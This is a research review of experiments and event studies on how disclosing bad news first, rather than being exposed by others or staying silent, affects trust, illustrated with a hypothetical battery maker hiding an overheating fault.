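# Trust after hidden or downplayed risks come to light: the evidence, and what it implies for AI developers

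## Trust, concealment and the three outcomes to compare

When an organization hides or downplays a danger and the truth later comes out, people may trust it less than if it had disclosed the danger first. Psychologists have tested this idea since the early 1990s in mock trials and written scenarios, and financial economists have looked for the effect in share prices. The answer matters to any firm that knows more about its products than its customers do, including developers of the most capable AI systems, because it affects whether disclosing a serious risk is in the firm's own interest.

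Suppose a firm that makes battery packs for electric bicycles finds in laboratory tests that a few packs in every thousand overheat badly after repeated fast charging. No customer's pack has caught fire yet, and nobody outside the firm knows of the result. The firm can disclose this bad news about itself before anyone else does, which researchers call stealing thunder. A journalist, regulator or rival can reveal it first, which is called third-party disclosure, or "thunder" in experimenters' shorthand. Or the result can stay secret permanently.

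An early experiment compared all three outcomes. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave 257 college students one of three versions of a criminal assault trial. In one version the prosecutor brought up damaging evidence about the defendant, in another the defense raised it first, and in the third it never came up. The third version, called the no-revelation condition, represents successful concealment.

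Much later work leaves out the possibility that the news never gets out. Claeys and Opgenhaffen (2016), in *Why practitioners do (not) apply crisis communication theory in practice*, recognize two timing strategies for an organization in crisis: tell first, or wait for inquiries and then respond. Comparing only these two assumes that the news will get out. The comparison shows how to soften a revelation, which is useful to a firm that already knows a newspaper will print the story. The battery firm doesn't know whether the news will get out if it keeps quiet, so its silence is a gamble that may or may not end in exposure.

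Suppose customers would rate their trust in the firm at 7 out of 9 if they never heard of the test, at 5 if the firm told them and at 4 if a newspaper did. Disclosure then scores one point higher than exposure and two points lower than lasting silence. A manager who had read only studies comparing disclosure with exposure would conclude that disclosure is best for trust, though those studies show only that it is better than being exposed. The numbers are invented, but their order follows the usual finding, which *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (Kotowski, 2004) draws from the early courtroom and political studies: people respond best to a source when they hear nothing bad, less well when the source confesses and worst when somebody else tells them. Whether silence is a good bet therefore depends on how likely exposure is.

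Claeys and Opgenhaffen also cite earlier writing suggesting that public relations practitioners know the advice to disclose first but rarely follow it. This looks less puzzling once we include the possibility that the problem never comes to light, although practitioners also hold back because they know so little in the first hours of a crisis.

The no-revelation condition is still an imperfect stand-in for successful concealment. As far as the students in the mock trial knew, there was nothing to hide. The design also leaves out the continuing risks of keeping a secret, such as an engineer talking or a battery catching fire. Successful concealment is even harder to study outside the laboratory, because it leaves no headline or date for researchers to work from. Research on real scandals therefore draws almost entirely on concealment that failed, and experiments are nearly the only way to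 observe all three outcomes under the same conditions.

### Trust and credibility

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something important to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other. A customer who charges the battery overnight next to the front door trusts the firm in this sense. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring the boss bad news.

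Credibility is a narrower idea, concerning how believable a source seems. Researchers usually break it into two judgments. In the account Kotowski adopts from older persuasion research, expertise is the judgment that a speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness is the judgment that the speaker is inclined to tell it. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, add that a credible source should also seem unbiased.

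People can judge a source's honesty and its competence differently, and one would expect them to when it has hidden a danger. If a newspaper reveals the battery test, readers have reason to doubt the firm's honesty but less reason to doubt its competence, since its own laboratory found the fault. Kotowski criticizes early experiments for combining everything into one credibility score, because a source that people think honest but incompetent can then get the same score as one they think competent but dishonest.

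Researchers use "trustworthiness" in two senses. For Mayer and colleagues, it covers ability, benevolence and integrity, so it includes competence. In the credibility experiments, it means honesty or sincerity, and competence has its own scale. A result about "trustworthiness" from one tradition therefore does not carry over directly to the other.

### Hiding a danger, playing it down and being wrong

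The firm conceals the overheating if it knows about it and keeps it from people who would want to know. It downplays the overheating if it tells them something but makes the danger sound smaller than its own evidence warrants, for instance by announcing "minor thermal variation in rare conditions". It gives sincere but mistaken reassurance if it says its packs are safe, believes this on decent evidence, and turns out to be wrong. A lying firm may use the same words, and outsiders often cannot tell the difference until internal documents show what the firm knew when it spoke.

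A firm can disclose a risk and downplay it in the same press release. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) tested whether lawyers who reveal damaging evidence about their own client must also present it as unimportant to benefit from doing so. Early disclosure had its usual benefit with mock jurors even without that framing. Telling first therefore has an effect of its own, and a firm that has disclosed a problem may still not have described its size honestly.

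When an outsider exposes the wrongdoing, the cases are even harder to tell apart. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues note that the audience cannot tell why the wrongdoer had not come forward. The wrongdoer may have been deliberately secretive, may not have known that anything was wrong, or may still have been planning to confess. This affects how to read a large part of the experimental evidence, because in a typical scenario of third-party disclosure, readers learn who spoke first and have to guess the rest. Such a scenario may well understate the reaction to a leaked memo that proves the firm knew, and it may overstate the reaction to a firm that can show it was honestly mistaken.

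### Whose trust, and how anyone can tell

Trust in a firm can differ from one group to another, so no single measure captures it. *Crises and Crisis Management* (Bundy, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2017), a review of research on organizational crises, stresses that a crisis affects many groups at once and that their needs may conflict. BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico hurt the company's finances and reputation, and also changed its dealings with customers, employees, local communities and governments. The battery firm would also face groups with different concerns. Its customers want free replacements, which its investors pay for. Regulators care about how soon the firm told them, and they can order a recall whatever the public thinks. Some employees knew about the test from the start, so nobody deceived them, but they learn how their managers behave when a result is inconvenient.

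The measures can also diverge. Experimenters mostly collect ratings, while firms watch sales and share prices, and politicians watch votes. Mayer and colleagues explain that conduct is a poor guide to trust because people cooperate with parties they distrust when they lack alternatives or when outside controls limit the harm those parties can do. A cyclist whose bicycle accepts only this firm's packs might rate the firm 2 out of 9 for honesty and still buy another pack. The share price depends on what investors expect the firm to earn, so captive customers like this could help it recover while the ratings stay low. It could even rise on the day of a confession if investors had feared something worse. Votes and verdicts are all-or-nothing, so even a large shift in opinion changes them only if it makes some people switch sides.

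Because of this, comparisons between studies need care. Kotowski describes three early experiments in which stealing thunder seemed to work best in a dating scenario, less well for a political candidate and least well in court. But the first experiment counted who agreed to a date, while the second collected ratings of persuasiveness and the third verdicts of guilt. We can't tell from these results how much of the difference came from the setting and how much from the outcome measured.

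### Vignette experiments, event studies and effect sizes

In a vignette experiment, people read or watch a short scenario and then say what they think or would do. Researchers write several versions that differ in one detail and assign them to participants at random, so any difference in the average answers beyond what chance would produce must come from that detail. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues told 201 Canadian undergraduates about a politician, "Brian Wallace", who had publicly opposed corruption and whose team had then accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some participants read that an oversight committee had revealed the donation, others that Wallace had. Every version said that he had returned the money, so that confessing would not by itself suggest that he had made amends. The students then rated his trustworthiness, expertise and credibility on separate scales from 1 to 9.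 *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) presents the method as a way to test cause and effect while giving up less realism than laboratory work usually does. It still gives up some, because a student who reads a page about a stranger has nothing at stake, hears no competing accounts and answers within minutes.

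An event study works from share prices instead, and estimates how much a piece of news changed the value of a firm. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the steps. The researcher fixes the date of the news and an event window around it, often that day and the next, since some announcements come after the stock exchange has closed. From an earlier stretch of trading, say the 120 days before the window, the researcher estimates how the share normally moves with the market as a whole. This gives a predicted return for the day of the news:

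predicted return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return. It is the part of the price change that general market movements do not explain.

Suppose the newspaper publishes the battery test on a day when the market falls by 2%, and the firm's share has an α of zero and a β of 0.5. The model predicts a fall of 1%, but the share falls by 6%, so the abnormal return is −6% − (−1%) = −5%. If the firm was worth $2 billion the evening before, the market's fall leaves about $100 million of the day's loss unexplained.

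Treating that figure as the loss caused by the revelation requires further assumptions. *Event Studies in Management Research* (McWilliams and Siegel, 1997) lists three: that share prices reflect new information quickly, that investors did not expect the news, and that nothing else of financial importance happened to the firm in the same window. The second is doubtful for scandals, because they tend to leak. If rumors had already lowered the share price by 3% in the week before publication, a window that opens on the day of the article would miss that loss. The −5% also combines the cost of the recall, the fines and lawsuits that investors now expect, and whatever they think the firm has lost in customers' confidence. The firm would have lost some of that even if it had announced the fault itself, so the raw figure overstates the loss from keeping quiet.

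Experiments report their results differently, as effect sizes. A common one is the correlation r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 (or −1) when one perfectly predicts the other. Across six experiments with 1,573 participants, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues put the advantage of confessing over third-party disclosure at r = 0.13 for trustworthiness. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, offer a simple way to interpret such numbers. Suppose 100 customers hear about the overheating from the firm, another 100 hear about it from a newspaper, and half of the 200 end up trusting the firm. If the source made no difference, 50 in each group would trust it. With r = 0.1, 55 of those who heard it from the firm would trust it, compared with 45 of those who read it in the newspaper. On a rating scale, r = 0.1 between two groups of equal size is a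 gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 0.4 points on a nine-point scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.

That is a small effect. For comparison, Funder and Ozer cite r = 0.11 for the relief that antihistamines give from sneezing and a runny nose, and an average of 0.21 across published findings in social psychology, which they think is too high because journals favor striking results. An r of 0.1 is little help in predicting how any one customer will react. It could still matter a good deal to a firm with a million customers if the effect holds outside the laboratory and does not fade, which a single reading of a vignette cannot show. An effect this small is also hard to detect. Funder and Ozer calculate that even with 400 participants the margin of error around r = 0.1 just includes zero, so an experiment on 200 students that finds no difference between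 confession and exposure is weak evidence that there is none.

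## Disclosing bad news before others do

*The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation* (Struthers and McMinn, 2012) describes a 1993 mock assault trial in which the damaging evidence was the defendant's two earlier convictions for the same crime. When the defense lawyer raised the convictions first, the prosecutor repeated them afterwards. A second trial, which 148 students heard, compared the same three outcomes in a civil negligence suit over asbestos exposure. The damaging evidence in that trial concerned the plaintiff's key witness, who brought it up himself in one version.

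In both trials, Williams and colleagues found that early disclosure reduced the damage by more than chance would explain. They had reasons to expect the opposite. Kipling Williams told Purdue News that a lawyer who opens with the worst fact about the client goes against the usual thinking about first impressions. In the criminal trial, jurors who heard about the convictions from the defense also heard about them again from the prosecution, and repetition normally makes a message stick.

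*Immunity to the "Stealing Thunder" Persuasion Tactic* (Weimann-Saks, 2013), a Hebrew-language article that reviews the courtroom research, reports that defendants could disclose damaging evidence early or fairly late in the trial and still benefit, as long as they did so before the prosecutor did. Defendants who admitted the evidence after the prosecutor had revealed it gained nothing. If the same holds for companies, a battery firm that admits a problem the morning after a newspaper reports it has probably waited too long to benefit.

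### The usual ranking and its exceptions

People usually fare best when their bad news stays hidden, less well when they confess it, and worst when someone else exposes it, but the size of these differences varies a lot. Kotowski cites an unpublished political experiment by Ondrus and Williams in which a candidate admitted taking part in a scandal. The admission raised voters' willingness to support the candidate almost to what it would have been without the scandal. If that were typical, a politician would lose very little support by confessing.

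In an experiment by Zablocki (1996), a female accomplice flirted with male participants while they waited for the study to begin, and suggested a date. Some of the men then learned that she had herpes, either because she told them or because they saw her bottle of medication. By Kotowski's account, 70% agreed to the date when she told them, 60% when they knew nothing about it and 50% when they saw the bottle. The sample was small, and Struthers and McMinn note that the differences were not statistically significant.

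Other studies of personal relationships don't strengthen the case. One, which used video dating advertisements for a recovering alcoholic, found no reliable difference between confession and exposure. Law (2008) found that participants considered a man with HIV far more desirable as a partner when they didn't know about it, and that who told them made no reliable difference. Kathrine Williams (2011), in *The Effects of Prior Knowledge and Stealing Thunder on Interpersonal Social Attraction*, had 120 participants meet an accomplice in person. Her results largely contradicted her hypotheses, and she suspected poor execution and unreliable measures. These studies offer little evidence that confessing generally works better than keeping a secret that never comes out.

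Kotowski interpreted his own experiment as giving little support to confession. He had 180 students read three short scenarios, one legal, one interpersonal and one relational. Thirty students read versions with no bad news, 30 read versions in which someone else revealed the bad news, and the other 120 read one of four kinds of confession. The middle column of the table averages the four confession groups.

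| Measure and scenario | Bad news never comes up | Speaker confesses | Someone else reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility (seven-point scale), legal | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.71 |
| Credibility, interpersonal | 4.66 | 3.87 | 3.44 |
| Credibility, relational | 4.76 | 4.95 | 4.56 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 100), legal | 48 | 45 | 46 |
| Persuasiveness, interpersonal | 67 | 44 | 53 |
| Persuasiveness, relational | 59 | 58 | 50 |

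Kotowski compared each confession group separately with the exposure group. He found almost no significant differences and questioned whether the effect was as robust as earlier researchers had reported. But the confessor's average credibility was higher than the exposed speaker's in all three scenarios, by about half a standard deviation in two of them. With only 30 students in a group, a difference of that size can easily fail a significance test.

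Persuasiveness did not follow this pattern. In the interpersonal scenario, the confessor was nine points less persuasive than the exposed speaker, but this difference was not significant because it did not exceed 15 points. It seems that people can find someone more believable for having confessed and still not be persuaded by the argument.

The interpersonal scenario is also the only one in which the bad news clearly hurt credibility. The speaker with nothing to confess was significantly more credible there than all the others. In the other two scenarios, exposure did so little harm that confessing could hardly reduce it. Kotowski suspected that the students had stopped caring. The packet was 25 pages long, some students complained about its length, and 33 of the 180 packets came back with so many blanks that he had to collect the data again.

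### From defendants to companies

Studies of organizations followed about ten years after the mock trials. Arpan and Pompper (2003) had journalists read a scenario, and Struthers and McMinn report that the journalists thought better of the story's subject when the subject had broken the news. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) told participants that a Pepsi product was making people sick. Participants found Pepsi more likeable and credible when the company announced this itself.

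*Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments in which consumers responded better to a company that disclosed a negative event itself than to one that a third party exposed. The difference appeared in their trust, their general opinion of the company and their choices. It depended heavily on what they had thought of the company beforehand.

### How much confession helps

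The best estimate of the effect's size comes from the six experiments of Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues. In the main one, with Brian Wallace and the prohibited donation, they also tested whether a confession works better if the confessor explains it. One group read that Wallace was coming forward because he did not want to break the public's trust and because dishonesty is unjust. Another read that he and his team had found the donation through an extensive investigation. Neither version revealed anything substantial about the donation itself. These are the average ratings on the nine-point scales:

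| | Committee reveals it | Wallace confesses | Confesses and says why | Confesses and says how he found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.76 | 4.75 | 5.63 | 5.73 |
| Expertise | 4.66 | 5.40 | 6.24 | 6.08 |
| Credibility | 4.34 | 4.90 | 5.75 | 5.66 |

Confessing raised Wallace's trustworthiness rating by about one point, and adding an explanation raised it by almost another point. Confession alone raised his credibility rating by only half a point, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Giving both explanations worked no better than giving one.

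Across all six experiments, confessing rather than being exposed improved ratings of trustworthiness (r = 0.13) more than ratings of credibility (0.09) or expertise (0.08). The pool includes experiments that had not produced clear results individually, so publication bias should affect it less than most. Three experiments concerned a politician's donation in Canada, one repeated that theme in Spain, and two involved a doctor who had neglected a patient after surgery. Students thought better of the doctor than of the politician, but who broke the news mattered about equally for both.

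The effect looks smaller in these correlations than in the raw ratings. Judging by the published standard errors, the ratings of Wallace's trustworthiness had a standard deviation of a little under 2 points, so his one-point gain was about half a standard deviation. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to an r of about 0.25. The paper gives 0.14 for the same comparison, apparently because its calculation uses all five groups in the experiment rather than just the two being compared. If the pooled 0.13 comes from the same method, it understates the gap too. Applied to Funder and Ozer's 200 customers, an r of 0.13 means that about 57 of the 100 who heard from the firm would trust it, against 43 of the 100 who read the newspaper. With an r of 0.25, the numbers would be roughly 62 and 38.

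The figure for explanations, by contrast, is probably too high. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report that explaining why one is confessing added a further r = 0.13 to trustworthiness, and they conclude that this roughly doubled the benefit. But the test statistic for the explanation (t = 3.61) is only about half as large as the one for confession itself (t = 6.97), in the same analysis and with groups of similar size, so the explanation probably added about half as much as the confession did. The explanation added r = 0.04 to credibility and had no reliable effect on expertise.

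Every explanation in these experiments was also flattering. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues mention the case of someone who discovered the problem by luck and confesses because a junior employee has threatened to go public, but they don't claim that such an explanation would help. A battery firm whose own tests caught the overheating can tell its customers something creditable, but it would have less to say if a supplier had stumbled on the fault.

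None of the six experiments included a group that never heard the bad news, so they cannot show how much Wallace lost by disclosing it rather than staying silent. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues left out that group because they had little doubt that the donation would damage him and wanted to use their statistical power to compare kinds of confession. They also made the accusation fairly certain. They suggest that denial might serve the accused better when the accusation is weak or inconsistent, at least until stronger evidence appears.

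### Why confession helps

One explanation is that people tend to believe speakers who say something against their own interest. Kotowski describes an experiment in which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) told participants about a speaker's background and audience, then had them read the speaker's presentation. Participants found the speaker more honest and more persuasive when the speaker did not take the side these facts had led them to expect. A confession is similarly unexpected, since listeners expect people to hide their faults.

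Williams and colleagues tested this idea on data from their mock jurors using path analysis, a statistical method for estimating how one variable affects another through a third. The results suggested that disclosure changed verdicts by making the source more credible. Fennis and Stroebe likewise found that perceived trustworthiness accounted for the benefit to companies.

Dolnik and colleagues could not confirm that credibility explains the advantage of confession. If it does, the advantage should shrink when the analysis holds credibility constant, and by Kotowski's account it did not shrink significantly. Kotowski thinks the test was inadequate, partly because it seems to have relied on a single combined credibility score. Other processes may also have contributed, so that much of the advantage would remain even if credibility explained part of it.

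Dolnik and colleagues favored the explanation that volunteering bad news changes its meaning. People don't usually volunteer damaging facts about themselves, so jurors who hear a defendant do it can make sense of it by deciding that the fact must be less damaging than it sounds. A customer of the battery firm might reason that no company would advertise a serious fault, so this one must be minor. That would be an awkward way for a firm to gain trust, because a customer who thinks the fault is minor may go on charging the battery overnight.

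The evidence is mixed on whether disclosing bad news first makes it seem less serious. Dolnik and colleagues found this effect in mock jurors. In Kotowski's study, students' answers about how negative the information was did not differ reliably according to who had revealed it. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that early disclosure could help an organization without affecting how severe people thought the crisis was. In *How to tell the crisis*, a 2025 study of companies that report their own violations of the law, self-reporting affected perceived severity, which affected anger and, in turn, attitudes and investment intentions. These effects also depended on the company's record of social responsibility. It seems that early disclosure sometimes makes a problem look less serious, and that it can help even when it doesn't.

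The remaining explanation is that people care less about old news. They value information more when it is scarce or secret, and a fact the firm has already announced is neither. If this were the main reason, the evidence should lose more of its force when both sides in a trial mention it. But Dolnik and colleagues found that confession worked equally well whether or not the opposing lawyer also mentioned the evidence, which Weimann-Saks takes as a reason to doubt the old-news explanation.

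Old news may put off reporters more than their readers. Struthers and McMinn describe three studies by Ondrus (1998). In one, journalists found a story about a politician who owed $300,000 in child support less interesting when he had disclosed the debt himself. In a study of real newspaper coverage, scandals that the politician had disclosed attracted fewer articles but appeared just as prominently. Wigley (2011) compared four sex scandals, including those of David Letterman and Tiger Woods, and also found less coverage for public figures who spoke first, though the scandals differed in many ways besides timing. But when Ondrus had participants write the story themselves, they wrote longer articles about the politician who confessed, perhaps because it was so unusual for a politician to confess.

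Of the three explanations, credibility has the broadest support, with evidence from both mock jurors' verdicts and consumers' choices. The others may well contribute in particular cases, and all three could operate together. A firm that discloses its own fault might seem more believable, face fewer follow-up stories and leave customers thinking the fault is less serious.

### When people see a tactic

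If disclosing bad news first works because it looks honest, it should stop working when people recognize it as a tactic. When Dolnik and colleagues had the opposing lawyer tell mock jurors that the defense was using the tactic on them, the advantage of disclosing first disappeared. Lee similarly found that early disclosure by organizations was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the crisis message was meant to persuade them.

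People may also learn to discount confessions. Weimann-Saks gave a road-accident case from Dolnik and colleagues' experiments to 25 retired judges, with an average of 20 years on the bench, and to 103 other retirees with a similar education. The other retirees felt more warmly toward the defendant when he disclosed the damaging evidence himself. On a combined score for feelings such as sympathy and perceived remorse, they gave him an average of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 4.7 when the prosecutor disclosed it. The judges' scores did not differ significantly between the two versions.

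There were few judges, partly because many refused to fill in the questionnaire, and a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in groups of 12 and 13. An effect as large as the one on the other retirees would probably have shown, but the exact size of that effect is uncertain because one of the published test statistics does not fit the averages. Sympathy had a limited effect even among the other retirees, whose combined score for guilt and sentence did not differ significantly by who spoke first. Similarly, Kotowski's students could find a speaker more credible without finding the argument more persuasive.

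A company's critics can point out that its disclosure was tactical, as the opposing lawyer did. If the battery firm confesses on Monday and a newspaper reports on Tuesday that its journalist had called the firm with questions on Friday, readers have good reason to see the confession as a tactic. The experiments suggest that the firm would then lose much of the credit for going first. Regulators and specialist reporters, who have seen many such announcements, may discount the confession even without the newspaper's report.

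How carefully people think about a case may matter too. Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006), in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, varied how much opportunity mock jurors had to work through the arguments. Confession made a guilty verdict less likely only among jurors who had to rely on surface impressions, and who seem to have used the source's credibility as a shortcut.

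That would be a problem for a firm that depends on investors and regulators, who have time to read the test results. But other experiments point the other way, so the question is still open. Kotowski cites the political study by Ondrus and Williams, which found a larger effect when participants could concentrate than when they were distracted. He also cites work showing that how much people enjoy thinking hard does not reliably predict how they respond to confession.

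### What the confession says and what the firm has done

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues summarize experiments by Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar (2021) in which highly specific confessions helped the wrongdoer's reputation more than less specific ones. People saw the detailed confessor as more transparent and remorseful. On this evidence, the battery firm would do better to publish the number of packs that overheated, the temperatures they reached and the charging pattern that caused the overheating than to announce "a potential issue affecting some products".

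A firm often has to disclose a problem before it knows all the details, and may have to correct some later. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues offer their explanations as a partial solution, since a firm can say immediately how it found the problem and why it is disclosing it, even while it is still investigating the cause.

Severity may also limit the benefit of disclosing first. Weimann-Saks reports that confession still softened the effect of fairly serious evidence in the courtroom experiments, but that it seems to stop working beyond some unspecified degree of seriousness. An assault conviction or a tainted soft drink is far less serious than a danger that could kill thousands of people, so it would be rash to assume that the same benefit carries over.

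The kind of wrongdoing also seems to matter. In *Should the shady steal thunder?*, Beldad, van Laar and Hegner (2018) had 273 Dutch participants read about an organization with either a harmful product or a moral scandal. When the crisis concerned a product, early disclosure led to more trust and willingness to buy than exposure by others. This supports early disclosure by the battery firm if customers see the overheating as a product fault. They may see it differently if they learn that managers knew of the fault and kept selling. But moral failure doesn't always cancel the benefit. Wallace had campaigned against corruption before his team took the prohibited money, and students still trusted him more when he confessed.

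In experiments by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, the advantage of confession did not depend on whether the wrongdoer also made amends. The wrongdoer made amends in every version of some experiments, and in only some versions or none of others. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021), a study that began with the views of 286 Korean participants, puts much more emphasis on follow-up action and transparency. Amends probably matter more to a cyclist who wants a faulty battery replaced than they did to students reading about a returned donation, who had nothing to gain from it.

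### Reputation and culture

Experiments on prior reputation seem to give conflicting results about who benefits from confession. Fennis and Stroebe found that companies with a poor reputation benefited from breaking bad news themselves, but for well-regarded companies it made no difference who broke it. Beldad and colleagues found that, after confessing, an organization with a good reputation was trusted more than one with a bad reputation.

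Fennis and Stroebe found that confessing helped only disreputable firms, while Beldad and colleagues found that respected firms were trusted more than disreputable ones after confessing. These findings can both be true. Suppose people rate their trust in a disreputable battery firm 2 out of 9 if a newspaper exposes it and 4 if it confesses, but rate a respected rival 6 either way. Confessing helps only the disreputable firm, yet the respected firm is still trusted more. Fennis and Stroebe's result is more useful to a manager deciding whether to confess, because it compares confession with exposure for the same firm. It implies that respected firms have less to gain from confessing.

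This may be because people don't expect honesty from a disreputable firm and so learn something new about it when it confesses. Customers of a respected firm may already assume that it would disclose a problem, and may excuse it if someone else does so first. In Lee's experiment, however, early disclosure worked better among people strongly attached to the brand. Being fond of a brand differs from thinking the company behaves well, but the two usually go together, and the experiments don't yet show why they would have opposite effects here. Reputation also affects how people react to a crisis, whoever announces it.

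Less is known about how culture changes the effect of early disclosure. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises from Western and non-Western settings, looking at the organizations' strategies, how they framed their messages and the emotions the public expressed. They concluded that early disclosure may not work in the same way, or as strongly, everywhere. Real crises also differ in their victims, industries and news coverage, so this comparison is only suggestive evidence that culture matters. The experiments with clearer designs come mostly from North America and Europe.

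### When discovery is unlikely

The chance of getting caught may also affect how much credit a confession earns. Krylova, Longacre and Phillips (2018) studied job applicants with past wrongdoing to disclose. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report that people who confessed in that study gained more credibility when a third party would probably never have discovered the offense. This fits the idea that credit comes from speaking against one's interest. An applicant gives up little by mentioning a conviction that will appear in a background check, but an employer can see that an applicant with a sealed record could have said nothing.

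Kotowski had tested a related idea. Two of his four kinds of confession told readers that somebody else could have revealed the bad news, which he expected to make the confession look self-serving. Readers noticed the difference, but it did not reliably change how credible they found the speaker. In the interpersonal scenario, average credibility was lower with this information (3.78) than without it (3.96), as he had predicted, but the gap was too small to distinguish from chance in his sample. The finding of Krylova and colleagues is therefore plausible but needs more support.

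If this holds, it changes the choice facing a firm with a well-hidden problem. A low chance of exposure makes silence safer, but it also raises the credit the firm would get for speaking. That credit may still be smaller than what the firm loses by revealing the problem at all, as the usual ranking suggests. The firm would also have to convince people that it could have kept the secret. The battery firm could do this by publishing the date of its test and confirming that no customer had complained and no reporter had called, but not if it had waited six months for the first fire.

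## How blame, past crises and reputation shape the damage

A firm that says nothing about a risk until the first fire may still keep much of its customers' trust if they decide that nobody could have foreseen the fire. Such judgments of blame are central to situational crisis communication theory (SCCT), which holds that an organization should match its response to how much the public blames it for a crisis. Timothy Coombs, a communication scholar, developed the theory from experiments in the 1990s, and he and Holladay named it in 2002. *Measuring a World in Crisis* (Page, 2018) reviews this research and adds a test on 1,000 people.

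### From blame to response

SCCT starts from attribution theory, a psychological account of how people explain events. When something bad happens unexpectedly, people look for a cause. If they decide the organization could have prevented it, they get angry and think worse of the organization. If they trace it to something outside the organization's control, they may feel sympathy instead. A worse reputation makes people less willing to buy, and anger may make them more likely to complain to friends.

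Applying the theory starts with working out what kind of crisis people think has happened. According to Page, Coombs and Holladay surveyed 130 students and sorted 13 kinds of crisis into three groups by how much blame each attracts. The table shows where different versions of the battery problem would fall.

| Group | Battery example | Blame | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | An outsider tampers with the packs, or spreads a false rumor of fires | Very little | Deny the rumor if it is false; otherwise mostly inform customers |
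| Accidental | A cell fails in a way that reasonable testing would have missed | Some | Diminish |
| Preventable | A worker assembles packs carelessly, or managers sell packs they know are dangerous | A great deal | Rebuild |

The second step adjusts for the firm's crisis history, meaning whether it has had similar crises before, and its prior reputation, meaning how people regarded it before the crisis. If either is bad, the crisis moves up a level, so people react to an accident roughly as they would to a preventable crisis. A bad crisis history or prior reputation is also supposed to hurt the firm's reputation directly, apart from any blame it adds.

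The third step is to choose a response that accepts a fitting amount of responsibility. A firm can deny that there is a crisis or that it has anything to do with it. It can diminish the crisis by arguing that it had little control over what happened, or that the harm is smaller than it looks. It can rebuild by apologizing or compensating people. It can also bolster, by reminding people of its past good works or praising its customers, but only as a supplement to the other responses. Diminishing a problem does not necessarily mean downplaying it misleadingly, since an excuse may be true.

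Two kinds of message come before any of these. With instructing information, the firm tells people how to protect themselves, for example by unplugging the battery. With adjusting information, it helps them cope by explaining what happened, expressing concern and describing what it is doing to prevent a repeat.

In Coombs and Holladay's experiments, a full apology after an accident protected the organization's reputation no better than an excuse combined with concern for the victims. Apologizing and compensating every time also costs more, and a lavish response can backfire if it makes people suspect that the crisis is worse than they had thought.

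### One fault, described twice

Suppose a battery catches fire in March. The firm, which has had no earlier recalls, tells customers to stop fast charging, offers replacements and explains that all the required safety tests had missed a rare cell defect. Customers treat the fire as an accident. The firm's advice, replacements and excuse are roughly what SCCT recommends.

In June a newspaper publishes the firm's own laboratory report, dated six months before the fire. The defect is just as rare as it was in March, but customers now know that managers could have warned them and didn't. The crisis is now in the preventable group, which calls for an apology and compensation. The firm must apologize after giving an excuse that left out the most important fact. Customers who hear competing accounts will tend to believe the source they find more credible, which by June is probably the newspaper.

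The report might also reveal a crisis history, because concealing small problems keeps a firm's record clean only until they become public. If the report lists 11 scorched packs that customers had returned under warranty, the March fire no longer looks like the first incident.

Situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) describes how people react to what they believe about a crisis, which may differ from what the firm knows. If the laboratory report stays secret, the excuse the firm gave in March may keep working. The theory only suggests why exposure could be damaging.

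### Past crises

The main early test of crisis history was an experiment by Coombs (2004) with 321 students and members of the public. Each participant read about one of four crises: workplace violence, product tampering, an accident caused by a technical error, or a recall caused by a technical error. Some were told that the organization had been through similar crises, some were told that it had not, and the rest were told nothing about its past. Page reports that a history of crises increased blame and lowered reputation, even in the two crises where the organization was a victim.

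One exception matters to a battery maker. Lee and Kim (2016), in *The buffering effect of industry-wide crisis history during crisis*, point out that Coombs found no relationship between crisis history, blame and reputation for the technical-error recall in follow-up tests. A first recall might therefore not make a second one much worse, at least if customers see both as technical faults. But this is one result from part of one experiment, so it may be noise.

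Lee and Kim ran an experiment on 235 American students, who read that a server fault at a fictional online retailer had exposed the personal data of a million customers. Students who had been told of significant earlier leaks at the company blamed it more than those told of a minor one (5.52 against 4.87 on a seven-point scale). They also rated its reputation lower (2.99 against 3.68). The differences were about half and two-thirds of a standard deviation, much larger than the usual benefit of confessing first. The two histories differed in both seriousness and frequency, so we can't tell which mattered more.

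The experiment also varied how common such leaks were across the industry. To the researchers' surprise, students blamed the company less when the whole industry had a bad record (4.95 against 5.43). Lee and Kim suggest that people who know a problem is widespread can attribute it to the industry's defects rather than the company's. But the company's reputation was no better (3.37 against 3.31). A battery firm that points out that its rivals' packs also catch fire might persuade people that it is less to blame without improving their opinion of it.

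In *Crisis history tellers matter*, Eaddy and Jin (2018) tested whether a good record earns an organization forgiveness. Their 3 × 3 experiment, with 174 students, varied the organization's crisis history and who told participants about it. Even a positive history could leave people with a negative view of the organization. A negative history provoked more anger when it came from the news media. Each of the nine versions of the scenario had only about 19 students, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between versions.

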